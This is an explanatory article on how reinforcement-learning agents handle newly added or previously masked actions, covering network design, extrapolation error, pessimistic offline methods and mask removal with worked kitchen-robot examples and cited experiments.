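# How reinforcement-learning policies generalize to newly added actions

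## Policies, values and the ways an action can be new

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more reward. Most methods fix the list of possible actions before training begins, such as the buttons of a game controller or the articles a website can recommend. These lists change in use, for example when a robot gets a second gripper, a shop adds products or a software assistant gains access to another program. Whether the trained agent will use a new action, ignore it or misuse it depends on the design of its network and on what happened in training.

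Textbook theory offers little help because its basic model, the Markov decision process, takes the full set of actions as given. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010), an early exception, models a decision maker who knows she is unaware of some actions and has a special "explore" action that may reveal more of them. She learns what a newly discovered action does by trying it. A neural network, by contrast, may assign a number to a new action before anyone has tried it.

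### A robot in the kitchen

Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask the reader to imagine making a salad with an unfamiliar set of tools. If a robot makes the salad, the state is whatever its sensors report at a given moment, such as a tomato on the board and an empty bowl. Its action set is the set of actions it can choose from at that moment, in this case picking up the knife, the spoon or the whisk. After each action, the kitchen enters a new state and the robot receives a reward, a number the designers have assigned to outcomes, such as 10 for a sliced salad and 1 for a mashed one. An episode is one attempt, from first action to last.

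The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor, gamma, for every step of delay. If gamma is 0.9, a robot that picks up the knife and gets rewards of 0, 0 and 10 for its first three actions has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A robot that mashes the tomato with the spoon straight away gets 1 and then nothing, so its return is 1.

The same action does not always lead to the same result, so what interests the designers is an average. The value of an action, or Q-value, is the return to expect after taking that action in a given state and following the policy from there:

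Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s with action a.

The value of a new action depends on what the policy does afterwards. For example, using a peeler has little value for a robot whose policy never goes on to slice what it has peeled.

The policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. One way to get a policy is to estimate the values and take the action with the highest estimate. Another is to have a network produce a raw number for each action, its score or logit, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum:

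π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives an example that converts the scores 3.0, −1.0 and 0.1 into the probabilities 0.932, 0.017 and 0.051. These could be the robot's probabilities of choosing the knife, the spoon and the whisk. Policy-gradient training learns such scores by trial and error. When an action leads to a better return than expected, the method raises its probability and lowers that of the others. Designers often add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choices spread out, so that the robot does not settle on the knife too early.

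A value of 8.1 is a prediction about reward that one can check. A score of 3.0 has no such meaning, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

That freedom has no effect until someone adds a tool. If a peeler is added with a score of 0, the robot will pick it up 4.4 percent of the time, and the knife's share will drop from 93.2 percent to 89.0. Now consider a second robot whose three scores are all lower by 10, at −7.0, −11.0 and −9.9. It behaves exactly like the first robot with the three old tools, so no test on those tools could tell the two apart. But if it is given the same peeler, also with a score of 0, it will choose the peeler 99.9 percent of the time. The example is extreme, because each policy-gradient step changes a state's scores by amounts that sum to zero, which tends to keep their average near where it started. However, the reward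 does not determine that average.

### Two ways to build the network

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven video games from the pixels on the screen. Some earlier networks took the situation and a candidate action as input, so they had to be run once for each action. Mnih and colleagues instead used a "separate output unit for each possible action", so one run gives the value of every action. Their networks had between 4 and 18 outputs, depending on the game. The design became standard for policy networks too.

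Inside such a network, the layers up to the last hidden one turn the state into a list of numbers, the features. Every action then has its own list of weights, and its score is the product of the two. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, write this as

z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a,

where φ(s) stands for the features of state s, which all actions share, and w_a for the weights that belong to action a alone. The last hidden layer of the Atari networks had 256 units, so each action owned 256 weights. A nineteenth action in an 18-action game owns none. There is no low score for it and no high one either. It has no place in the network.

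Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Grid*, ran into this limit when they tested trained maze-running agents on altered action sets without retraining. When the change required more network outputs, the saved weights would not load, so the results table has dashes for those cases. Their own method can handle some added actions because its network outputs coordinates and a search then picks a good action near that point. With two extra actuators (the parts that move the agent), the median reward fell from 9.58 to 8.28 in a maze where neighbouring coordinates stand for similar actions. In a maze without that order, it fell to −4.95, the result for never reaching the goal. The method failed in both mazes with four extra actuators. It also failed in both when the original actuators were only shuffled, because training had fixed the meaning of each output and the weights contain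 no information about which actuator it now controls.

The alternative is to feed the network a description of the action. In the kitchen the description might be a tool's length, weight and sharpness. Researchers call such a list of numbers an action embedding when similar actions have similar lists. The network takes the state and one description, returns one score, and runs again for the next tool. Jain and colleagues write the resulting policy as

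π(a_i | s, A) = exp f(c_i, s) / Σ_j exp f(c_j, s),

where c_i is the description of action i and A is the set on offer. The number of actions enters only through the length of the sum, so a fourth tool means one more term and no new weights. A description can also be plain text. He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, built a player for text games in which one network reads the situation, another reads each possible move, and the product of the two results is the value.

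Both designs date back to at least the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, which compared a network with a separate output for each action to a single network that takes state and action as input. The survey noted that finding the best action can be hard with the second design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2015) explains that this design becomes too slow when there are very many actions, because it scores each one separately, but that what the network learns about one action carries over to similar ones, including actions that were not in its training. The usual policy network, by contrast, "cannot extend to previously unseen actions".

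A network that can score a new action may still score it badly. For example, a network trained on a knife, a spoon and a whisk may have learned to give sharp tools high scores. It would then score a peeler well but give a razor blade too high a score.

Some recent systems fit neither description, because they spell their actions out. Hou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network that emits bytes, which a decoder turns into a number, a list or a piece of text. The environment then accepts the result or rejects it with a penalty of 0.1 in reward. The network never received a list of actions. Trained separately on three tasks and then frozen, it succeeded in 36 of 60 trials at a key-and-door puzzle, 50 of 60 at reaching the far corner of a grid and 29 of 60 at balancing a pole. Such a system already gives a command some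 probability before the environment starts accepting it, though training will often have lowered that probability along with those of other useless byte strings. Much the same is true of language models that call tools by writing out their names.

### Five ways to be absent from training

A new action is one that the policy can take now but could not take, or never took, during training. This definition covers at least five situations, which affect the weights differently.

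The network may have no output for the new action. If the peeler is added after the robot was built with three outputs, training has not set any weights for it. Someone has to choose a fourth list of weights, and the peeler's first scores are computed from those weights and the features. If the weights are all zero, the score is 0 in every state, with the consequences described above.

An action can also be new when the policy already has an output for it, but an action mask, a filter that sets the probability of listed actions to zero, has blocked it throughout training. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show in a four-action example that the masked action's score receives a gradient of exactly zero. The weights that produce this score therefore stay near their random starting values, while training on the other actions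 changes the features they multiply.

An action can also be available to the robot but have no effect. If the peeler is in a locked drawer, for example, the robot wastes a step each time it reaches for the peeler. In this case, training does affect the action's score. Zabounidis and colleagues show that the updates lower the score in states where the agent tries the action and, through shared features, in states the agent has not yet reached, where the action would have worked.

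An action can also be available throughout training but never tried, like a peeler the robot never picked up. Neither a value network nor a softmax policy learns anything about the peeler from the robot's other actions, but training affects its score differently in each. In the value networks of Mnih and colleagues, the training error compares prediction and target only for the action taken, so the peeler's own weights get no correction. The network still outputs a value for the peeler, and researchers call the error in such a value extrapolation error. In a policy network with a softmax, the probabilities must sum to one, so an update for one action also changes the scores of the others. In Huang and Ontañón's example, with four equal scores and a reward of 1, the step after a success raises the score of the action taken in proportion to 0.75 and lowers each of the other three in proportion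 to 0.25. The peeler's score therefore falls when the robot does well with the knife, and it would rise when the knife does worse than expected.

Finally, the network may have only a description of the action. The peeler has no weights of its own, so its score comes entirely from weights trained on the other tools. He et al. point out that an update for one move in their text-game player in effect updates the model of every move, since all moves pass through the same network. The update therefore also affects moves that haven't been written yet.

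### With practice and without

Researchers use three terms for what happens once the new action is available, and the differences decide what an experiment can show.

Zero-shot generalization means using a new action with the weights fixed and no practice in the task. Jain and colleagues set out this problem for reinforcement learning in 2020. They test it with actions deliberately kept out of training, and give the agent recordings of how those actions behave.

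In-context learning also leaves the weights unchanged, but the agent's input includes what has happened so far. If the robot tries the peeler and the skin comes off the carrot, the record of that in its input raises the peeler's probability at the next step. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on their own history of actions and observations. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, add that the input must contain evidence the model can use to improve its later decisions, not just a prompt.

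People who work on language models separate zero-shot generalization from in-context learning differently. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) counts zero-shot prompting, in which the model gets instructions but no examples, as a form of in-context learning. Under the stricter usage, a language model that reads a tool's description and calls the tool correctly the first time has generalized zero-shot, and in-context learning starts when the results of its calls are added to its input and change what it does next.

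Fine-tuning changes the policy's weights. While training OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, the developers kept making more game actions available to it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the "surgery" they used to transfer the learned weights to a network of a different shape, which they then continued to train. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) describes a method meant to require smaller changes. The policy uses an intermediate representation of actions, and when the action set changes, the developers adjust the decoder that translates this representation into actual actions.

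Practice can correct a bad initial score only if the agent tries the action. A policy that scores the new action 14 below its highest-scoring action will choose it less than once in a million steps, and an agent that never picks up the peeler collects no evidence about it, either in its input or for updating its weights. The initial score therefore matters for all three. What determines that score, and can anyone know it before the action becomes available?

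## What training data settle about an untried action

The kitchen robot's training record cannot determine the value of a new peeler that the robot has never used. Suppose the record covers 10,000 salads in which the robot used only the knife, the spoon and the whisk. Two value functions could give those three tools the same values in every state, while one gives the peeler a value of 0 and the other gives it 20. Training measures how far a value function's predictions are from the recorded results. No recorded result followed a choice of the peeler, so both functions have exactly the same error, and their errors would still be equal after another 10,000 salads with the old tools.

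Statisticians say that such a value is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) treat the problem this way in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, where they estimate how well a policy would do using data from another policy that never took some of the relevant actions. Without further assumptions, only the range of possible rewards limits the value. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and gamma is 0.9, the peeler's value could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

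A learning program still outputs a value for the peeler. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) analyzed the simplest case, where the program keeps a table with one value per state and action and learns from a fixed set of recordings. They proved that the learned values are correct for an altered environment in which every unrecorded action immediately ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. The peeler therefore keeps its initial value however long training lasts. If that value is high, the program may choose the peeler for that reason alone, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

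### What a linear model fills in

A table treats every action as unrelated to the others. A model that works from descriptions can do better, but only along the directions in which the tried actions differed. Suppose two numbers describe each tool, its size and its sharpness, and the model computes

value = w₁ × size + w₂ × sharpness.

During training, the robot had a small spoon, (1, 0), worth 1, and a large spoon, (2, 0), worth 2. A w₁ of 1 predicts both values correctly. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the prediction error times the number it multiplies. Sharpness was 0 for both spoons, so training never changed w₂ from its random starting value.

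The designers now add a ladle, (3, 0), and a paring knife, (1, 1). The model gives the ladle a value of 3 whatever the starting weights. It gives the paring knife 1 + w₂, which is 1 if w₂ started at 0, 1.7 if it started at 0.7 and 0.3 if it started at −0.7. If only the paring knife and the small spoon are on the counter, a robot that takes the tool with the highest value will pick up the knife after one training run and the spoon after another, even though both runs used the same data and fit them perfectly. Designers can add weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step and would bring w₂ close to 0. The two tools would then have about the same value, but because of the designers' choice of method rather than anything the robot had experienced.

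Even the ladle's value depends on an assumption, namely that value grows in proportion to size. The formula

value = size − c × (size − 1) × (size − 2)

gives both spoons their recorded values for any number c, and it gives the ladle 3 − 2c. If c is 1, the ladle is worth no more than the small spoon, perhaps because it does not fit into the bowl.

### How far smoothness narrows the range

Assuming that similar actions have similar values is often more plausible than assuming a particular formula. Suppose that value changes by at most L per unit of distance between two descriptions, a condition called Lipschitz continuity. If a tried action is worth v, an untried action at distance d from it must be worth between v − Ld and v + Ld.

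Suppose L is 4 and the tried action is worth 2. An untried action 0.5 away is then worth between 0 and 4, and one 0.1 away is worth between 1.6 and 2.4. If the robot also has a known action worth 3, it can rule out the action at distance 0.1, which is worth at most 2.4. Given these data, the action at distance 0.5 could be better or worse than the known one. If there are several tried actions, each gives an interval for the untried action's value, and the true value must lie in all of them.

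Khan and colleagues derive bounds of this kind, but they assume smoothness across situations, not across actions. They assume that similar users respond similarly to the same article, which limits how users who never saw an article could have responded to it. They tested the method on data from Yahoo's front page, which had shown articles to visitors at random. They discarded some of the data to imitate a website that never showed the less promising articles to visitors who were unlikely to click. They then estimated the click rate of policies that would show those articles to more people. A fitted model's predictions were too high. With L set to 1, the bounds were 73.5 to 91.5 percent narrower than bounds that assumed no smoothness.

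L is hard to choose. The steepest change among the tried cases gives a lower limit, but the true function may be steeper where there are no data. In another of their experiments on a standard classification dataset, the fitted model satisfied the condition with L = 2 in every sample of 1,000 cases but in only about 11 percent of samples of 10,000. More data can therefore show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough. Khan and colleagues recommend asking how smooth the function would have to be for a decision to hold. In the example above, the robot can rule out the action at distance 0.5 only if L is below 2.

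Higbee (2022), in *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, comes closer to the case of a newly added action by assuming how the outcomes of different actions are related. An experiment in rural Kenya had offered households a connection to the electrical grid for 0, 15, 25 or 35 thousand shillings. Higbee considered fifteen prices, spaced 2.5 thousand shillings apart, and bounded demand at the eleven untested prices by assuming that demand falls as the price rises, and less steeply at higher prices.

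Even with bounds on the value of a new action, we still need a rule for choosing. Suppose the best tried action is worth 3 and a new one is worth between 2 and 6. Under a worst-case rule, we keep the tried action because the new one might be worth only 2. Higbee notes that such a rule never selects a new action unless it is certain to beat the tried ones. Higbee instead uses minimax regret, which selects the action with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best available choice. Keeping the tried action could lose 3, while switching could lose at most 1, so minimax regret favors the new action. On the Kenyan data, this rule assigned untested prices to more than 97 percent of the population.

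None of these bounds helps with a network that has a separate output for each action, because the network has no measure of the distance between the peeler and the knife.

### Neural networks beyond their data

When a network takes descriptions of actions as input, its design determines how it generalizes to untried ones. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained standard networks on simple mathematical functions and examined their predictions outside the training range. The networks were made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Along any direction away from the origin, the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

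The networks did extrapolate linear functions well when the training data covered all directions. Errors were much larger when one input had the same value throughout training, as sharpness did for the two spoons. Networks also need broader coverage than the linear model. Two tools whose descriptions are not multiples of each other are enough to determine the linear model's two weights. For a ReLU network, Xu and colleagues' simplest proof uses examples on both the positive and negative sides of every axis, and it assumes a network of infinite width.

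With straight-line extrapolation, predicted values that are rising at the edge of the action data keep rising beyond it. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports measurements of this effect in simulated robots, whose actions are continuous motor commands. The researchers trained value networks on recorded commands and then searched for the command with the highest predicted value in each state. In four datasets, the recorded commands had an average size of 62 to 84 percent of the maximum. The commands with the highest predicted values averaged 95 to 99 percent, near the motors' limits, where there were few or no data.

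Predictions are more reliable for actions that lie between tried ones. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022) found low errors inside or near the convex hull of the data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the data points. However, the hull depends on which features are used to describe the actions. If the description omits stiffness, a new tool may lie between the knife and the spoon in length, weight and sharpness and still be useless because it bends.

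### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value favors actions it overrates, so errors in the values of untried actions don't average out, and they do more harm as a result. Suppose there are ten untried tools and the network is as likely to overrate as to underrate each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it overrates at least one is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 percent, and the agent is more likely to choose a tool that is overrated.

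Fujimoto and colleagues, who coined the term extrapolation error, showed how such errors spread. Q-learning, a common way of learning values, does not wait for the end of the episode. It trains the value of a recorded action towards a target made from the reward r and the highest value in the next state s′:

target = r + γ max_b Q(s′, b).

If every tool in the next state is truly worth 1, but the network assigns an untried one a value of 5, the target is too high by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The error then spreads to the estimated value of an action the robot did try, and from there to the values of earlier states.

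Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. One agent collected data as it learned, while the other trained on the same data with the same algorithm but never acted itself. The second agent did far worse in every trial. The researchers also trained an agent on a million steps recorded from an expert. This agent soon learned to prefer actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

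An agent that can act while it learns will try an action it overrates, get a poor return and lower its estimate of the action's value, but an agent that learns from fixed recordings never gets this correction. Either agent can continue to underrate an action, which is one reason some recommender systems add a bonus to the scores of untried items.

Errors in an untried action's estimated value can spread during training only if the maximum includes that action. An action that designers add later therefore cannot have distorted the older values this way. But when the agent picks the highest value from a list that includes new actions, it is again likely to choose an action whose estimated value is too high.

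### Pessimistic value learning

Researchers who work with fixed recordings usually make the agent pessimistic about actions that the data do not cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the reverse of the usual strategy for agents that can gather new data, which is to raise uncertain values so that the agent collects the missing information.

Fujimoto and colleagues' method restricts which actions the policy can choose. One network learns to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones in a given state, and another adjusts each proposal slightly. A value network then picks the best of the adjusted proposals. An action unlike anything in the recordings never becomes a candidate, so its value does not affect the choice.

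Another approach keeps all the actions but subtracts a larger penalty from the estimates of those with less data. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse an algorithm that works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step it uses the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and takes the action with the highest result. If the knife has an estimate of 3 and a penalty of 0.2, and a peeler has an estimate of 5 and a penalty of 4, the results are 2.8 and 1, so the robot uses the knife.

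Jin and colleagues distinguish two reasons, besides imperfect optimization, that a policy learned from recordings can fall short. It may choose a poor action that looked good by chance, or the recordings may lack information about the best actions. Their penalty removes the losses from the first, and they prove that no method can remove those from the second. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) states the resulting guarantee that the learned policy can compete with any policy that the data cover well. If the best policy uses a newly added action that is missing from the data, the guarantee does not apply to that policy.

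Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the pessimism into training itself. A common version of their method adds this term to the ordinary prediction error, for each recorded state s and recorded action a:

α × [ log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) ].

Training makes the term smaller by lowering the values of all actions and raising the value of the recorded one. The downward push on each action is proportional to its softmax probability, so an action with an unjustifiably high value falls fastest. For example, if a recorded action has a value of 2 and an untried one has a value of 5, the untried action receives 95 percent of the push.

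The ordinary prediction error pulls the recorded action's value back towards what the data support. When values are stored in a table, nothing does this for the untried action, so its value keeps falling, though more and more slowly. Where it ends up depends on α and the length of training, not on what the action does. Kumar and colleagues prove that their method can keep values at or below the true ones, but for simplicity the proof assumes that every action appears in the recordings, so it does not cover an action that was never taken.

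### The cost when the new action is good

Pessimism keeps the robot from using an untried peeler, whether the peeler is bad or good. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot-machine arms over 100 rounds. One arm pays out half the time, and the recordings contain only that arm. Ni and colleagues trained a set of networks to predict the payouts. The networks' predictions were similar for the recorded arm but varied widely for the other, and the researchers used this variation as a measure of uncertainty. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always stayed with the recorded arm, no matter how good the other one was.

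They compared this agent with a Bayesian one, which trained without a penalty on all the payout rates that were possible according to the networks. The Bayesian agent learned to try the unknown arm briefly and then settle on the better of the two, a case of in-context learning. It did slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when the unknown arm was bad and much better when it was good. This is because an agent that spends ten rounds on the unknown arm before choosing can expect 46 payouts if that arm pays 10 percent of the time and 90 if it pays 90 percent, while staying with the known arm yields 50 in both cases.

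Results on larger problems are more mixed. Ni and colleagues tested their method on 33 datasets, mostly recordings of simulated robots. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, 5 of the 7 with medium-quality behaviour and a moderate variety of actions, and only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality behaviour and little variety. Adding a strong penalty to the method lowered its average score on twelve locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 57.4, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. But on one dataset of medium-quality hopping, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. So dropping pessimism altogether is not a safe default, even for an agent that can adapt once it starts to act.

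Other recent methods are designed to be pessimistic only where the network is likely to be wrong. In *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods undervalue many untried actions. Their method trains the value of an untried action towards that of a nearby recorded action, but only inside the convex hull of the data or close to it. This builds the smoothness assumption into training. The method should work well for a peeler that performs about as well as similar tools, but it will undervalue a peeler that is much better than anything similar.

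The method in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* trains the network to give the lowest possible value to motor commands 100 or more times beyond the robot's limits, which makes values slope downwards at the edge of the data. It also enlarges the rewards and normalizes the network's hidden layers, so that raising the value of a recorded command has less effect on distant commands. On a set of maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, the method averaged 81.6, against 60.6 for the best earlier methods in the comparison and 40.8 for conservative Q-learning. The benchmark did not include newly added actions. If the robot later got stronger motors, its new commands would lie beyond the old limits, in the direction where training had pushed values down.

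Pessimism does not harm every kind of generalization. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) studied generalization to changes in the environment when the actions stay the same. In their main example, a robot arm trains with its shoulder at four points around a circle and must then reach the centre from other points. They proved that under certain conditions the values can be too low by any amount without affecting performance at the new points, as long as they are equally low in situations that differ only by a rotation. Milder pessimism can do worse if it is uneven. When the action itself is new, the method is designed to be uneven, because it penalizes the untried peeler and not the knife.

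## Removing an action mask after training

Designers often use action masks to enforce the rules of a game or the limits of a machine. They may later remove a mask to allow a forbidden action, or because the program that computes the mask exists only in the simulator. The network already has an output for the masked action, so the action gets a nonzero probability as soon as the mask is removed.

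### How a mask changes the gradient

Huang and Ontañón work through an example with four actions that all have a score of 1, so the softmax gives each a probability of 0.25. To mask the third action, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before it applies the softmax. The third action's probability is then practically zero, and the other three have 0.33 each. If the agent takes the first action and gets a return of 1, the policy gradient for the four scores is

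(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

The third number is exactly zero because the probabilities no longer depend on the third score. Whether that score is 1, 5 or −5, the mask replaces it with the same negative number, and the other actions keep their probabilities of 0.33.

The third action's score affects the probabilities only after the mask is removed. The action then has a probability of 25 percent if its score is 1, 95 percent if it is 5 and less than 0.1 percent if it is −5. Extreme cases do occur. *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) describes a masked training run that broke down after about 1.5 million steps because the network had come to put all of its probability on an invalid move. Masking that move left no probability for the valid ones.

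Huang and Ontañón prove that the policy gradient is still correct when a mask changes the scores. The policy gradient theorem, on which these training methods rest, requires the action probabilities to change smoothly with the network's weights. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are smooth. The network, mask and softmax therefore form an ordinary policy, and the numbers above are its correct gradient. However, the same weights without the mask define a different policy, and the proof does not cover that policy's return.

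### An action masked in every state

Suppose the kitchen robot's network has an output for the peeler, but a mask blocks the peeler in every state. The peeler's score is the product of the features φ(s) and the peeler's own weights w. After each choice, training changes those weights by

learning rate × (gradient of the peeler's score) × φ(s).

If an action is masked throughout training, the loss gradient with respect to its logit is always zero, so the output weights for that action keep their random initial values unless weight decay shrinks them. An entropy bonus doesn't change this as long as it is computed from the masked probabilities.

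Training changes the features but not the peeler's weights, so the peeler's score comes from applying untrained weights to trained features. Suppose its weights are (0.1, −0.2) and the features in some state are initially (1, 1), giving a score of −0.1. If training changes the features to (8, 1), the score rises to 0.6, although the robot has learned nothing about the peeler. In another state, where the trained features are (1, 8), the score is −1.5. If the other tools score 3.0, −1.0 and 0.1 in both states, the robot would pick up the peeler 7.8 percent of the time in the first state and 1.0 percent in the second.

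How much the score can vary depends on the size of the starting weights. Stable Baselines3, a widely used library, starts the output weights of its policy networks at a scale of 0.01 by default, according to *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of design choices, recommends making the last layer's starting weights 100 times smaller because policies then train better.

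The scale of the initial weights also affects what happens when a mask is removed. With the library's usual initialization, and fewer actions than features, each action's initial weight vector has a norm equal to the scale. If the feature vector has a norm of 20, an always-masked action's score must lie between −0.2 and 0.2 at a scale of 0.01, and between −20 and 20 at a scale of 1, which Huang and Ontañón used.

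A designer can therefore predict that small starting weights will give the action a score close to zero. Its probability still depends on the other three scores. If they are 10, −5 and −5, the robot will pick up the peeler about once in 22,000 steps. If they are all close to zero, it will pick it up about a quarter of the time. The robot would therefore use the peeler mostly in states where it doesn't strongly favour any of the old tools, whether or not a peeler is useful there.

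### What happened in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón tested mask removal in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent controlled a base and a worker, and it earned 1 point each time the worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to the base. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The agents trained for 500,000 steps with proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method, on square maps of four sizes. The researchers averaged results over four random seeds.

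At each step, the agent had to choose the location of the unit to act, the type of action, the target of any attack and five other details, such as the direction of a move. The network scored the options for each choice separately, so it needed only 1,188 outputs on the largest map, which had about 3 billion possible combinations. Most combinations were invalid. That map had 576 locations, and the agent could usually command only two units, so a randomly chosen location would contain one of them about once in 288 tries.

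The researchers compared four ways of handling invalid actions. The first used a mask in both training and testing, and the second used a mask only in training. In the third, which they call naive masking, the agent chose its actions with the mask, but the program computed the gradient as if there were no mask. The fourth used no mask and subtracted 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 from the reward for each invalid action.

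| | 4×4 map | 10×10 map | 16×16 map | 24×24 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask in training and testing | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Mask in training only | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| Naive masking | 59.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Best of the four penalties | 40.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there the result depended on their size, with a return of 40 for a penalty of 0.01 and a return of 0 for a penalty of 1. On the 10×10 and 16×16 maps, agents with a penalty of 0.01 or more learned not to select invalid units but gathered almost nothing. The masked agents found their first reward within 0.1 percent of the training time on every map, while the penalty agents needed 0.4 to 3.4 percent on the three larger maps.

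Naive masking gave the highest return on the smallest map, where the agent learned to cross the map for additional resources. But the policy changed much more between updates than with the ordinary mask, and on the largest map training took 49 percent of the available steps to reach the target return, compared with 18 percent. Naive masking also changes the scores of masked actions. In the four-action example, the third score would fall after a success with the first action, as if the third action had been available. Whether a masked action keeps its untrained weights therefore depends on a detail of the program that many descriptions of masking leave out. Huang and Ontañón did not test the naive agents without their mask.

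When the researchers removed the ordinary mask, the agents wasted many of their moves. They selected a location without a unit of their own about 81 times per episode on the smallest map and 151 to 166 times on the two largest. Huang and Ontañón conclude that the agents could still behave usefully to some extent and did much better than those trained with penalties. That comparison holds on the three larger maps, but on the smallest map the best penalty agents did better.

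One likely reason for the decline on larger maps is that they have more invalid locations. Suppose the agent's two units each have a score of 3 and every other location has a score of 0. The agent is then 20 times as likely to select a given unit as a given invalid location. The 14 invalid locations on the smallest map have a combined probability of 26 percent, while the 574 on the largest map have a combined probability of 93 percent. Many of these locations probably never held one of the agent's units during training. If so, a mask blocked them in every state and their weights stayed untrained.

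The experiment has two limits. The mask covered only two of the eight components, the acting unit and the attack target, so even the masked agents could issue invalid commands, such as harvesting in a direction with no resources. More importantly, removing the mask added only useless choices. The experiment therefore measured how often a policy wastes moves and could not show whether it would recognize a useful new option.

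### Masks that block dangerous or useful actions

Safety researchers call a mask that blocks risky actions a shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared agents trained with and without one. When the researchers ran them all without a shield, the agent trained without one did best, even when the shielded agents had lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. Zabounidis and colleagues likewise found that policies trained only with masks collapse without them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns against switching a shield off suddenly, because agents rely on it too heavily. It proposes applying the shield less and less often during training, so that the agent experiences the consequences of actions the shield would have blocked.

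Some masks also block good actions. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) trained agents to manage the stock of a business that sells five units per period on average and can order 0 to 100 units in steps of 10. One mask allowed only orders within 10 units of what a standard rule recommends, and another allowed only orders at least as large as the recommendation. With variable delivery times and a low cost for lost sales, the agent without a mask had the lowest average cost per period, at 3.27 compared with 3.56 and 3.79 for the masked agents. When lost sales cost four times as much, both masks helped.

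Stappert and colleagues did not remove the masks from the trained agents, so what follows is an inference from the argument about untrained weights. In the low-cost case, the rule never recommended more than 18 units, so the first mask blocked orders of 30 or more in every state. Removing it would make eight untrained outputs available. An agent that samples from its probabilities might then occasionally order 100 units, enough for about 20 periods of sales. Smaller orders that the mask had blocked only in some states would also become available there, but the network would have trained weights for those orders.

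Masks on continuous commands raise a different problem. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged walker with a power limit that ruled out more than 92 percent of possible motor commands in every state. The better of their two masked agents averaged a return of 1,942, and an agent trained without the limit averaged 2,178, a small difference given how much the results varied. Only 0.05 percent of the unmasked agent's commands would have been within the limit.

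Here too, the researchers left the masks on the trained agents. The better mask shrinks each command towards the centre of the allowed range, so removing it would make the walker carry out its usual commands at full strength, but would not expose any untrained weights. For example, if the network outputs 0.8 for all six joints, the mask reduces each value to about 0.33, so removing the mask would more than double the command to each joint.

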